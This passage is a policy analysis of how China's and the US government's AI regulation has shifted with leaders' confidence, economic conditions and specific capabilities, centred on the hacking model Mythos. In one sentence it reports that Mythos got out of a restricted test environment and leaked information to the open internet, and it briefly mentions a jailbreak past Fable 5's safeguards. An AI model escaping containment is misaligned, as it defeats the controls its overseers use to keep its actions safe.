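The rules on AI were much milder than the wider crackdown. Platforms added the switch for personalisation, but regulators could not enforce vague provisions such as the duty to "actively transmit positive energy". The rules' main importance was that they created the registry that regulators later adapted for chatbots, and that the officials who wrote them learned which demands engineers could meet. Finance, online shopping, ride-hailing and tutoring suffered far more than AI development did. The period is therefore strong evidence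 that the government would accept losses to private business for political ends, and weaker evidence that it would hold back AI.

### How the generative AI rules changed in 2023

ChatGPT arrived when the Chinese economy was in trouble. Growth was 3.1% in 2022, the second-lowest figure in at least forty years. Property investment was falling, and some local governments could not pay salaries. In November and December 2022 people in several cities protested against the pandemic lockdowns. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and the government then stopped publishing the figure for a time. American controls on advanced chips, announced in October 2022, also looked at the time as though they might cripple Chinese AI. They turned out to do less damage at first than people feared, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the limits.

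The Cyberspace Administration nevertheless began with a strict draft in April 2023. Companies would have had to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, a standard that no model trained on internet text could meet. They would also have had to ensure that their products' output was true.

Chinese legal scholars and AI researchers held roundtables on the draft and published articles proposing changes to specific clauses. Baidu had opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to a limited number of invited users a month before the draft appeared, and it quietly lobbied for similar changes. Singer and Sheehan call the scale of these objections unprecedented in Chinese AI policy. The final rules, published in July, included many of the critics' suggestions.

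| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Companies must guarantee its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Companies must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Companies must take steps to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Forbidden output | Companies must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Companies must stop it promptly and correct the model, with no fixed deadline |
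| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the public in China does not use the service |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan under the rules themselves | No separate fine, but penalties under existing laws |

The final version also encouraged companies to develop Chinese chips and share computing power. It kept the ban on content that threatens the state and the requirement to uphold "core socialist values".

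The draft came from the Cyberspace Administration alone, but seven agencies signed the final rules, including the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. The commission had not signed the rules on recommendation algorithms or deepfakes, and it did not sign the labelling rules of March 2025. It is responsible for growth, and it joined in when the rules threatened a technology that the government wanted for growth. The commission was listed second, which Singer and Sheehan treat as a sign of its new influence because the order of signatures on a major Chinese regulation reflects which agencies matter. Its position is weaker evidence than its presence, because the ministries listed after the Cyberspace Administration follow the State Council's standard sequence, in which the commission comes before education, science, industry and public security.

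The 2023 rules are the clearest case of a shift in China's AI policy because two aims conflicted in the same document and the balance between them changed within three months. We can't tell from the rules exactly what changed it, because the leadership's fear of falling behind, the weak economy and the companies' lobbying all gave officials reason to loosen them, and a draft may lose its harshest clauses in any ordinary consultation. To judge whether this change was routine, we would need to know how much the Cyberspace Administration's earlier drafts changed when the leadership felt strong. Singer and Sheehan also raise the possibility that officials came to see chatbots as less dangerous than social media because each answer reaches only one person.

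The government continued in the same direction afterwards. Technical standards made it clearer how developers should comply, and plans for a comprehensive national AI law were delayed. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the rules took effect. Companies filed 64 generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The government held chatbots back until it had rules for them and then let them spread, which fits the idea that controls made the technology politically safe.

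Safety policy followed a different course. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) found that AI safety had risen on the government's list of priorities, although competition with other countries still shaped how officials approached it. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. This suggests that feeling behind did not make the government lose interest in every kind of limit.

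### DeepSeek and an unfamiliar combination

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Singer and Sheehan think its success surprised China's leaders as well as foreigners. Officials invited leading AI developers to high-level Party meetings, and local governments and state-owned companies hurried to adopt DeepSeek's models. Doctors used them to help plan treatment, and officials used them in searches for missing people. Sheehan cites a later assessment in the newsletter ChinAI that called this adoption "shallow, narrow, and slow".

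The economy did not recover along with the leadership's confidence. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups in the first quarter of 2025 was almost 50% lower than a year earlier, and Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, put youth unemployment at more than 17%. According to figures Sheehan cites from the data company ITJuzi, investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024 and was on track for roughly the same in 2025. The number of deals was rising, so conditions were better than the quarterly figure suggests. But investment in AI companies outside China had reached around $100 billion by early September.

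The theory has two conditions, each with two values, which makes four possible combinations.

| | Strong economy | Weak economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaders feel behind** | 2017 to early 2020: heavy investment, few rules | Late 2022 to early 2025: looser rules |
| **Leaders feel level or ahead** | 2020 to late 2022: tighter control | Since early 2025: no earlier case |

Leaders have more reason to loosen control when they feel behind or the economy is weak, and more reason to tighten it when they feel strong or the economy is growing. After DeepSeek, China's leaders had reason to tighten control because they were confident, but with a weak economy they also had reason not to frighten companies and investors. Singer and Sheehan therefore made no firm forecast, though they saw early signs of tighter control and thought an economic recovery would make more of it likely.

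They also write that confidence and growth had moved together in every earlier period, but their own evidence shows otherwise for 2017 to 2020, when the economy was strong and the leadership still felt behind. The government regulated lightly both times it felt behind and tightened control when it felt strong, so confidence alone is enough to explain all three earlier periods. The state of the economy alone would not explain the first, when growth was strong and rules were few. The years since 2025 are therefore the first real chance to see whether a weak economy restrains a confident government.

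### What the government did after DeepSeek

The biggest development measure was the AI+ plan, which the State Council published on 26 August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Sheehan considers its adoption targets, more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, too vague to measure. They are meant to show officials and companies what the leadership will reward, as the 2017 plan did. The plan is mostly about using existing kinds of AI and contains little about frontier models.

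The same method may produce less this time. Local governments have to spend money to respond to the call, and Sheehan cites a Rhodium Group projection that fiscal revenue would fall to about 19% of GDP in 2025, from about 25% in 2015. Fitting AI into a hospital or a factory is also harder than connecting a restaurant to a payment app. Singer predicts most projects will stall before they solve such problems. Sheehan gives more weight to the counterargument that Shanghai, Shenzhen and other rich cities can still afford to experiment, and that private investors will follow if the results are good. Both say the earlier crackdown left investors wary. If so, a government that tightens control when it feels strong can make it harder to stimulate the industry when it next feels weak.

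A government that turns to technology because growth is weak fits the theory well. DeepSeek's success may have made the later version of the AI+ programme more ambitious, but it cannot have prompted the programme. Ren (2025), in *China's Approach to AI Development and Governance*, traces AI+ to the premier's work report of March 2024, ten months before DeepSeek released R1.

Singer and Sheehan regard the labelling rules of March 2025 as one of the first signs of renewed control. From that September, companies had to put visible labels on AI-made content and add hidden tags to the files. But the earlier deepfake rules had already required labels, so the new ones extended an existing policy. Their timing may also reflect the 2017 plan, which, according to Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China*, had called for preliminary legal and ethical frameworks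 by 2025.

*愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) reports that the Chinese government already restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, senior managers of state companies and important university researchers. By July 2025 some DeepSeek employees had reportedly handed in their passports, and officials had told leading AI researchers to avoid the United States. Zhejiang authorities also screened investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek's leaders. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba needed official approval to go abroad. According to 吳, new exit rules in force from 15 September let officials stop people from leaving the country if they might endanger industrial or technological security. By the end of September, Bloomberg's sources said that the spouses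 and children of some executives needed permission too.

These limits are a form of control, but they are poor evidence of confidence, because a government that feared losing scarce engineers to a richer rival would impose them too. The Ukrainian news site Internetua reports that Bloomberg's sources linked the officials' worries to the American company Meta's $2 billion purchase of the Chinese AI company Manus, which the Chinese government later forced Meta to undo. The theory treats control as the opposite of development, but keeping engineers in the country is an attempt to protect development.

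### The new five-year plan and the missing AI law

China's leaders gave AI a much larger place in the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 than in the previous one. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics research organisation, counts 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the plan of 2021. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the newsletter aisafetychina, reports only 30 in the new plan, so the number depends on how one counts. The plan endorses AI+ and calls for "exploring pathways" towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level ability. It also calls for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments, and for risk management throughout an AI system's life. Most of this continued the policies of the previous two years.

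Readers disagreed about the plan's tone. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called it "remarkably subdued" on AI for a country whose developers had built seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reported that many researchers saw confidence in the plan. Meicen Sun, a researcher it quoted, recalled that five years earlier Chinese science officials still thought of themselves as catching up.

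The rules of 2026 combined growth and control even more closely. In May the government published a framework for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, the framework aims for 70% adoption across major industries by 2027 and includes mandatory standards, filing requirements and product recalls in sensitive fields such as health care. Low-risk industries would regulate themselves. In April the Cyberspace Administration and four other authorities had adopted rules on human-like AI services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China and four co-issuing authorities adopted Interim Measures*. These rules took effect in July. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, sees a move from broad principles to detailed rules based on risk.

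China still had no comprehensive AI law in early November 2026. Discussion of one had grown during the crackdown, and the government put the law off after ChatGPT was released, as the theory would predict. On 3 November an official of the planning commission promised to speed up work on such a law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). This could be a sign of returning control, though the same official promised laws to secure the supply of data and computing power. Two Chinese legal scholars, Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin, had argued in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) that the immediate priority was to remove legal barriers to AI development, with a national law to follow once conditions were right. Until a draft appears, nobody can say whether the law would restrict companies more than it helped them.

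Control increased after DeepSeek, as we would expect if confidence alone mattered, but no AI company suffered anything like the fine on Alibaba or the destruction of the tutoring industry. A weak economy may have moderated the government's response. Officials may also have learned from the damage of the first crackdown, in which case they would have been more careful even in a boom.

### Other causes of the same pattern

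The theory makes a clear prediction for only two of its four combinations, and each of those has occurred once. Two successes are limited evidence for a theory devised after the events it explains, especially since other things changed at about the same times.

The crackdown coincided with the pandemic, Xi's campaign against inequality and preparations for the Party's centenary in 2021. Confidence in AI cannot explain why the government also acted against private tutors. A leadership extending its control over society would have regulated algorithms too. The looser period began just after the Party congress of October 2022, where Xi secured a third term, and overlapped with the end of the lockdowns. Relief from political pressure and the need to restart the economy would probably have helped private companies even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

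The growth figures don't match the periods neatly either. Growth was 2.3% in the year the crackdown began and 3.1% in the year the rules on recommendation algorithms took effect. It was recovering to 5.4% in 2023, when the government softened its generative AI rules. Youth unemployment makes 2023 look much worse than growth does. An analyst who chooses the indicator afterwards can usually find one that fits, so a proper test would require choosing it in advance.

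Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor writing in the DigiChina collection, instead describes "trigger-based regulation", in which officials let a technology grow and intervene when its risks become visible and politically important. This explains the early lack of rules without reference to confidence, and it fits the algorithm rules, which came after recommendation systems had gained hundreds of millions of users. It fits the April 2023 draft less well, because officials proposed strict rules for chatbots before any Chinese company had opened a rival to ChatGPT to the general public.

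The most serious difficulty is measuring confidence. Singer and Sheehan have evidence from outside AI regulation, such as market shares in facial recognition, but those figures describe Chinese companies, not what the leaders thought of them. If we infer the leaders' confidence from their decision to tighten control, we cannot then use that confidence to explain the decision. Official language helps little, as the conflicting interpretations of the five-year plan show.

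Even asking officials directly may not show whether a government feels confident. A government that felt behind would have dismissed the American calls for a slowdown in September 2026, but one that felt strong might have done the same because it saw no need to slow down. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found that Chinese officials and state media responded mainly to the demands for tighter chip controls and the attack on the Communist Party that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had combined with his proposal. In conversation, some influential Chinese policy specialists expressed interest in slowing down. Internal assessments of the gap with American models, written before officials chose a policy, would be better evidence of confidence.

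### Has the aim changed at all?

Ren describes a government that has promoted AI steadily since 2015, with an industrial plan that year, a robotics plan and a three-year AI plan in 2016, the national plan in 2017 and the AI+ programme from 2024. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes the Chinese government as regulating algorithms while subsidising data centres, computing power and deployment, and seeing no contradiction between the two. The government still seemed interested in developing AI in 2022, while the crackdown Singer and Sheehan describe was under way. That year, the planning commission launched a national network to send computing work from the coast to western provinces with cheap energy, and Shanghai passed its own regulations on AI development.

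If adoption was always the aim, the four periods differ mainly in how much freedom companies had to pursue it. This explains why investment plans continued through the crackdown, but it doesn't explain the draft of April 2023, which would have slowed adoption considerably, or why the government rewrote it within three months. Singer and Sheehan's theory is more useful here because it helps explain how much freedom the government allows companies at a given moment. The government's long-term commitment to AI seems to have been much more stable.

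The theory explains little about how a government deals with other countries. China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, when its leaders felt behind and the economy was weak, and proposed an international AI organisation in July 2025, when they felt much stronger. Neither confidence nor growth explains why it pursued international AI governance both times. Lawmakers ratified the agreement establishing that organisation on 6 November 2026, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). This was within weeks of a government proposal to control exports of 23 AI-related technologies, which ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes. Confidence and growth don't explain that combination either. To explain why a government invites other states to use its technology and also restricts what they can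 have, we need to know what it wants from them.

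## Which capabilities change a government's incentives

A government can offer other countries a weather model and refuse them a hacking tool without contradicting itself, because the two do different things for whoever has them. Predictions about AI policy often ignore such differences and treat AI as a single prize. The usual argument has three premises:

1. AI will give a state a large military or scientific advantage.
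2. The advantage will go to whichever state gets there first.
3. Governments can see this in time to act on it.

The conclusion is that governments will put development ahead of restraint. The argument also needs the seldom-stated premise that restraint would make a government lose its lead. All four premises hold for some capabilities and fail for others.

### Testing the premises

The best evidence of a large advantage comes from computer security. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw had gone undetected for 16 years in video software,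 in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to selected companies so that they could repair their own systems. By June about 50 organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Finding flaws faster doesn't necessarily make a state stronger, since a program's owner can use the same discovery to repair it. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that by September reports of flaws had reached record levels but attacks had not risen in proportion. A government may also be unable to use the advantage that one of its companies has. In early March, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" and required the armed forces to stop using its models.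 This followed a dispute over autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, which Kahn (2026) describes in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

The second premise depends on how long a lead lasts. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, said in June 2026 that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) contrasts this estimate with the view that China's better test scores don't prove it has overcome its shortage of computing power. Anthropic's lead over its American competitors was even shorter, since OpenAI announced a model for computer security, GPT-5.5-Cyber, within two months.

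The value of a lead in AI depends on how quickly a country can use it. An attacker can exploit a new software flaw the day it is discovered, so a country that had the best hacking model to itself for six months could seriously harm a rival. Scientific gains come more slowly. Suppose AI doubles the productivity of a country's research over ten years, and a rival follows the same path nine months behind. At any given time, the rival's research would be only about 5% less productive. That is a real disadvantage, but it gives the rival little reason to abandon its safety rules.

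An AI developer may not foresee a capability, so officials may not either. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* relays Anthropic's account that some of the model's hacking skills emerged from general improvements rather than deliberate training. Those skills would not have appeared in a training plan. Governments learned of them because the company tested the model and published the results, and a more secretive company could have kept them from its own government.

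Withholding a model from public sale can lengthen its developer's lead, at least until the lost sales start to hurt the developer's research budget. Trailing laboratories can learn from a rival's public model by distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Founder Park, a Chinese publication for entrepreneurs that ChinaTalk translates, argued that once the best models are no longer on public sale, trailing laboratories will lose this source and struggle even to find out how the models work.

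### The properties that matter

A government gains more from having a capability first when the advantage is larger and the lead lasts longer. Easy copying shortens the lead. It also undermines domestic limits, because a ban achieves little if anyone can download an equally good model from abroad. If criminals or terrorists could use the capability, a government has a reason to limit its release even when it has no rival state.

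Reliability matters because a system that its owner can't fully control endangers the owner. ChinaTalk reports that Mythos got out of a restricted test environment and leaked information to the open internet. Finally, a capability that officials can't see doesn't change policy until somebody shows it to them.

Besides restricting or developing AI, a government can choose state control of access, where it lets companies build a model but decides, or helps decide, who may use it. The table shows which policy each combination of properties should favour, assuming that officials can see the capability.

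| Capability | Policy it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large advantage, long lead, little use to criminals | Development, in secret if possible | The state gains most by having it alone |
| Large advantage, short lead, useful to criminals | Fast development with state control of access | The state wants the capability and wants few others to have it |
| Small advantage, hard to copy, useful to criminals | Restriction | Limits work and cost the state little |
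| Small advantage, easy to copy, useful to criminals | Better defences | Limits at home would not stop attackers |
| Large advantage, unreliable under its owner's control | Restriction until it is reliable, unless a rival is close | The state's own system could do the damage |
| Wide economic benefit, easy to copy, little use to criminals | Development and open release | Sharing costs little and wins foreign users |

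Rulers who fear losing power would also consider whether their opponents at home could use the capability. A hacking model that could expose officials' private messages might frighten them more than one that could shut down a port.

### The American response to Mythos

The Trump administration came into office opposed to restrictions on frontier laboratories. After the Mythos announcement, some of its members began to argue for some regulation, according to a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Sacks and other industry figures had called him. The draft would have given the government 90 days with a model, and the version Trump signed on 2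 June cut this to 30, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

The official text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to do the following with other officials:

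- Develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, in consultation with other officials.
- Design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether a model under development is covered, and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government could also choose those partners together.

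The same section rules out using any of this to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The 30 days come before a model goes to its first outside partners, possibly long before its public release. Trump also used the order to spread the capability among defenders while trying to find out who else would get it. He told agencies to strengthen federal networks, set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

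The order set no binding limit because developers can decline. The order is also difficult for outsiders to judge. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or when companies would use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished on 10 September. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that independent research centres with security clearance check the assessments.

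On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed a binding restriction under a different law. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a public model built on Mythos, with safeguards to block its hacking capabilities. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone.

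Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had uncovered a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. If Anthropic was right, officials saw a real capability but misjudged the danger of one demonstration. The third premise of the argument from advantage does not allow for that kind of mistake.

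The department lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the ban. The government had put restriction ahead of a leading company's business for 18 days, then let that business resume in return for continuing influence over access. It did not stop Anthropic from training stronger models. This is close to the policy predicted in the table for a large advantage with a short lead and obvious criminal uses.

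The government's existing dispute with Anthropic may have been part of the reason for the ban. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, wrote on X that he couldn't tell whether the ban was an attack on the company or extreme caution about national security. Kahn also quotes Ball's complaint that the same administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China. But the dispute can't be the whole reason, because OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request that month.

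The ban also had drawbacks that a government might overlook at first. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that it would lead many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch".

### The Chinese response

Chinese officials sought access to Mythos and did not get it, according to another ChinaFile contributor. Analysts in China at the consultancy IDC, in comments translated by ChinaTalk, pointed out that Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals run much of the software in which Mythos had found flaws. American companies could learn of a flaw and repair it early, while Chinese ones had to find it themselves. This is somewhat overstated for open-source software, because anyone can install a repair once its maintainers publish it. But attackers can also learn from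 a published repair where the flaw was, so users who are slow to install it are in more danger than before.

Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, made the loudest call for a Chinese equivalent to Mythos. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that in June he called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China must not leave in American hands alone. In the same speech, according to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*, he said that nuclear powers had never fought a nuclear war because each could deter the other, and that China needed an "equivalent strategic deterrent capability". Without one, Americans could examine Chinese systems at will and China could not respond, which Zhou called "one-way transparency".

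Nuclear weapons are a poor guide to hacking because a country can display a missile without losing it, while a government that reveals a software flaw gives its rival the chance to repair it. The victim of a hack may also be unsure who attacked. Secrecy is therefore more useful in hacking than in deterrence, and two countries with equally good models could both be tempted to strike.

Zhou had a commercial interest, because he was promoting his company's own model, Tulongfeng, as the "Chinese Mythos". He said that it had found 3,432 flaws, of which the government had confirmed 105. He admitted to being 20–30% behind American models, according to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”* (2026). No independent tests support any of these figures. Still, Quartz (2026) notes that Zhou sits on China's top political advisory body, so officials were likely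 to hear him.

Chinese law also gives the state direct access to the software flaws that such tools find. Researchers must report flaws to security agencies, which can use them for attacks. Eugenio Benincasa of ETH Zurich told Insurance Journal (2026) that this control could give China's AI capabilities "greater operational impact". A Chinese model somewhat weaker than Mythos might therefore be as valuable to the Chinese government as Mythos was to the American government, which was in court with its developer.

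China's official reaction was muted at first. In his September essay, the state security minister Chen Yixin called Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but he didn't accuse anyone of using them against China. The new safety framework published the next day is guidance without legal force. There is better evidence of urgency to build an equivalent among Chinese security companies than in any state budget.

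### Why one capability pushed both ways

A government gains from having an AI model that can hack, and loses when a rival state or a criminal gang has one. Development policy helps it get such a model, and limits on release help keep the model from others. A government can strengthen both policies at once because they affect different people's access.

The American and Chinese governments responded differently because only the American government could control access to Mythos. American officials could restrict the model, share it with chosen defenders and monitor who used it. Chinese officials could only repair their own systems and encourage a domestic version. If a Chinese laboratory had built Mythos first, Beijing would have controlled access to it for the same reasons, and American security companies would have demanded an equivalent.

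A lead also makes restriction more useful, a point missing from the argument from advantage. Withholding a model keeps its abilities from criminals only until someone else releases an equally capable one. If Sacks's estimate is right, a Chinese model as capable as the April 2026 one should appear between October 2026 and January 2027. An American government that restricted access to gain time for repairs would have had to finish most of them by then. Anthropic says defensive work may take years.

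What happens afterwards depends partly on China. If a Chinese company published its equivalent as an open-weight model, American limits on release would protect very little. But criminals could also use that model to attack Chinese hospitals and power stations. The Chinese government would have its own reason to stop the release, even if that meant losing the foreign users that open models attract.

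### Military programmes that needed no new civilian rules

The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone video. Google worked on it but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after thousands of employees protested, and other companies took over. Maven grew into a system that combines data from many sensors and helps officers choose targets. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2024 that about 20 people in an American army corps using Maven could match a targeting team of about 2,000 in the Iraq war.

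The Pentagon did not need Congress to relax any civilian AI rule to get that large advantage. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems for purely military use, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover only services for the public. When a capability is useful mainly to soldiers, a government can usually develop it while still regulating civilian AI.

Armed forces and their suppliers come into conflict when a supplier limits how its technology can be used. Google's employees did not want to work on warfare at all. In 2026, Anthropic wanted to exclude two uses, while the Pentagon insisted on buying models "for any lawful purpose". A general-purpose model makes such disputes more likely, because the armed forces want the same product that a company sells to schools and banks.

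Evidence on Chinese programmes is thinner. Martin describes leaked technical documents that appear to show a state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in neighbouring countries, and perhaps for training AI to help with them. The documents suggest that someone in the Chinese state was preparing to use AI for attack as well as defence. They do not show how well the platform works or whether a real attack followed.

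### Scientific capability and the Genesis Mission

The largest American programme to use AI for science, the Genesis Mission, began before Mythos existed. Trump signed the order creating it on 24 November 2025, and it covers all 17 of the Energy Department's national laboratories and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026). It aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade by connecting supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and scientific data. In February the department published a list of 26 problems for the programme to work on, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026).

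In July the Department of Energy announced 278 awards worth up to $5 billion in total. Institutions belonging to the department and its nuclear agency lead 87 of the projects (Skinner, 2026). More than 15 federal agencies now contribute (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). By October the first year had 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

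The funding for Genesis is strong evidence of development policy, but it is less clear whether it replaced other spending. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, writes that the programme's director, Darío Gil, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the programme. If those reports were right, the government was putting AI ahead of other science as well as regulation.

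Genesis rests on expected results and on rivalry with China. According to Skinner, a White House science report that accompanied the July awards was mainly about outcompeting China in AI. Trump signed the original order almost a year before AI produced its most famous scientific result so far, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI and released it on 20 November 2026.

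A proof like this is a weak reason for a government to change course. Anyone can read it, so the country where it appeared gains no lasting advantage, and it gives an attacker no quick way to break encryption that relies on large primes. It matters for policy because of what it implies about the model that found it. An official has to infer from a theorem that the same model might help design medicines or weapons, whereas a flaw in a power station's software requires no such inference. Two weeks after the proof was also too early to look for its effects in a budget or a law.

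Officials have been quicker to react to cyber capabilities. Chen named two models in print, and CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons on the day the export controls ended. Trump's June order names no model, but A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* credits Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber with reshaping the administration's approach.

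AI that speeds up AI research could matter more than hacking or mathematics. Suppose two countries' models each improve by one point a month, the leader is six points ahead, and a model with 100 points doubles the speed of its country's research. The leader reaches 100 when the follower is at 94. Six months later the follower reaches 100 too, but by then the leader is at 112. From then on both improve by two points a month. The follower is still six months behind, but the gap in capability has doubled from six points to twelve.

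Being first is worth more in this example, even though the lead doesn't last any longer. To gain more than a temporary advantage, the leader has to use the larger gap within six months, for example by hardening its defences or hiding its methods. The gap would keep growing if speed increased further.

The ability to accelerate AI research is also the hardest for officials to see, because it is used inside companies and its results look like ordinary progress. The classified tests in Trump's order measure only cyber skills, so a model that greatly accelerated AI research but was mediocre at hacking could fall below the threshold. Companies have been more alert to this capability. One ChinaFile contributor says that Chinese laboratories all began to pursue coding ability after Anthropic described it as the key to AI that improves itself.

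### Why Beijing was not more alarmed

In the spring of 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked a panel in Washington why AI had not done more to destabilise relations between the United States and China. He said that if he were Xi Jinping and heard American laboratories' claims about transforming the economy, he would find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable". The panel largely left the question unanswered, according to *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025).

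Chinese leaders may not have believed the laboratories. At the annual meeting of China's legislature in 2024, most delegates who discussed artificial general intelligence treated it as a distant goal with little connection to the country's economic problems, although some had called for a crash programme the year before. Disbelief was reasonable, since the people making the claims were also raising money. Disbelief also helps explain why Mythos had more effect than years of forecasts, since Chinese security companies could compare Mythos's results with flaws in software they used themselves.

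Rinehart prefers a different answer, that Chinese leaders think the country that uses AI most widely will win. Xi's instructions to the Politburo in April 2025 emphasised applications, industry and China's large market, and the AI+ programme has since turned that emphasis into policy. On this view, China could gain more from AI even if an American laboratory built the best model. This answer has the most evidence behind it, but it fits some capabilities better than others. Wide adoption may decide who gains from AI in factories, but a hacking model can do damage with only a few users.

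The third answer is that Beijing was alarmed and hid its response. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was "quite possible" that China had very good models in private, and that Americans would be arrogant to assume otherwise. The lack of public evidence doesn't show whether a secret programme exists, since a government would try to hide one. But building a frontier model would require many advanced chips, and Chinese companies have complained of a shortage. A small military project to adapt existing models would be much easier to hide than an independent attempt at general intelligence.

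Chinese companies have been more openly ambitious about AI than their government. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has long called general intelligence his company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke of going beyond it to superintelligence. In its five-year plan, the government committed only to exploring general intelligence. It seems to be keeping the option open without making general intelligence the top priority for public spending.

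Future spending and model releases could help distinguish between the three answers. If disbelief was the reason, demonstrations such as Mythos and the Riemann proof should move state funds towards frontier research. If leaders think adoption matters more than frontier research, most of the money should stay with applications however impressive the American results become. Concealment would be more plausible if a Chinese laboratory suddenly released a model far better than its known chips and earlier work could explain.

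Krejsa's word "tenuous" suggests another reason for calm. A government can tolerate being second if it expects to copy each advance within months and lose little while it waits. That was sensible with chatbots, but it is harder to accept when a foreign model can find the flaws in a country's banks and power grid before the country has a similar model of its own.

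## When a rival's choices make caution too costly

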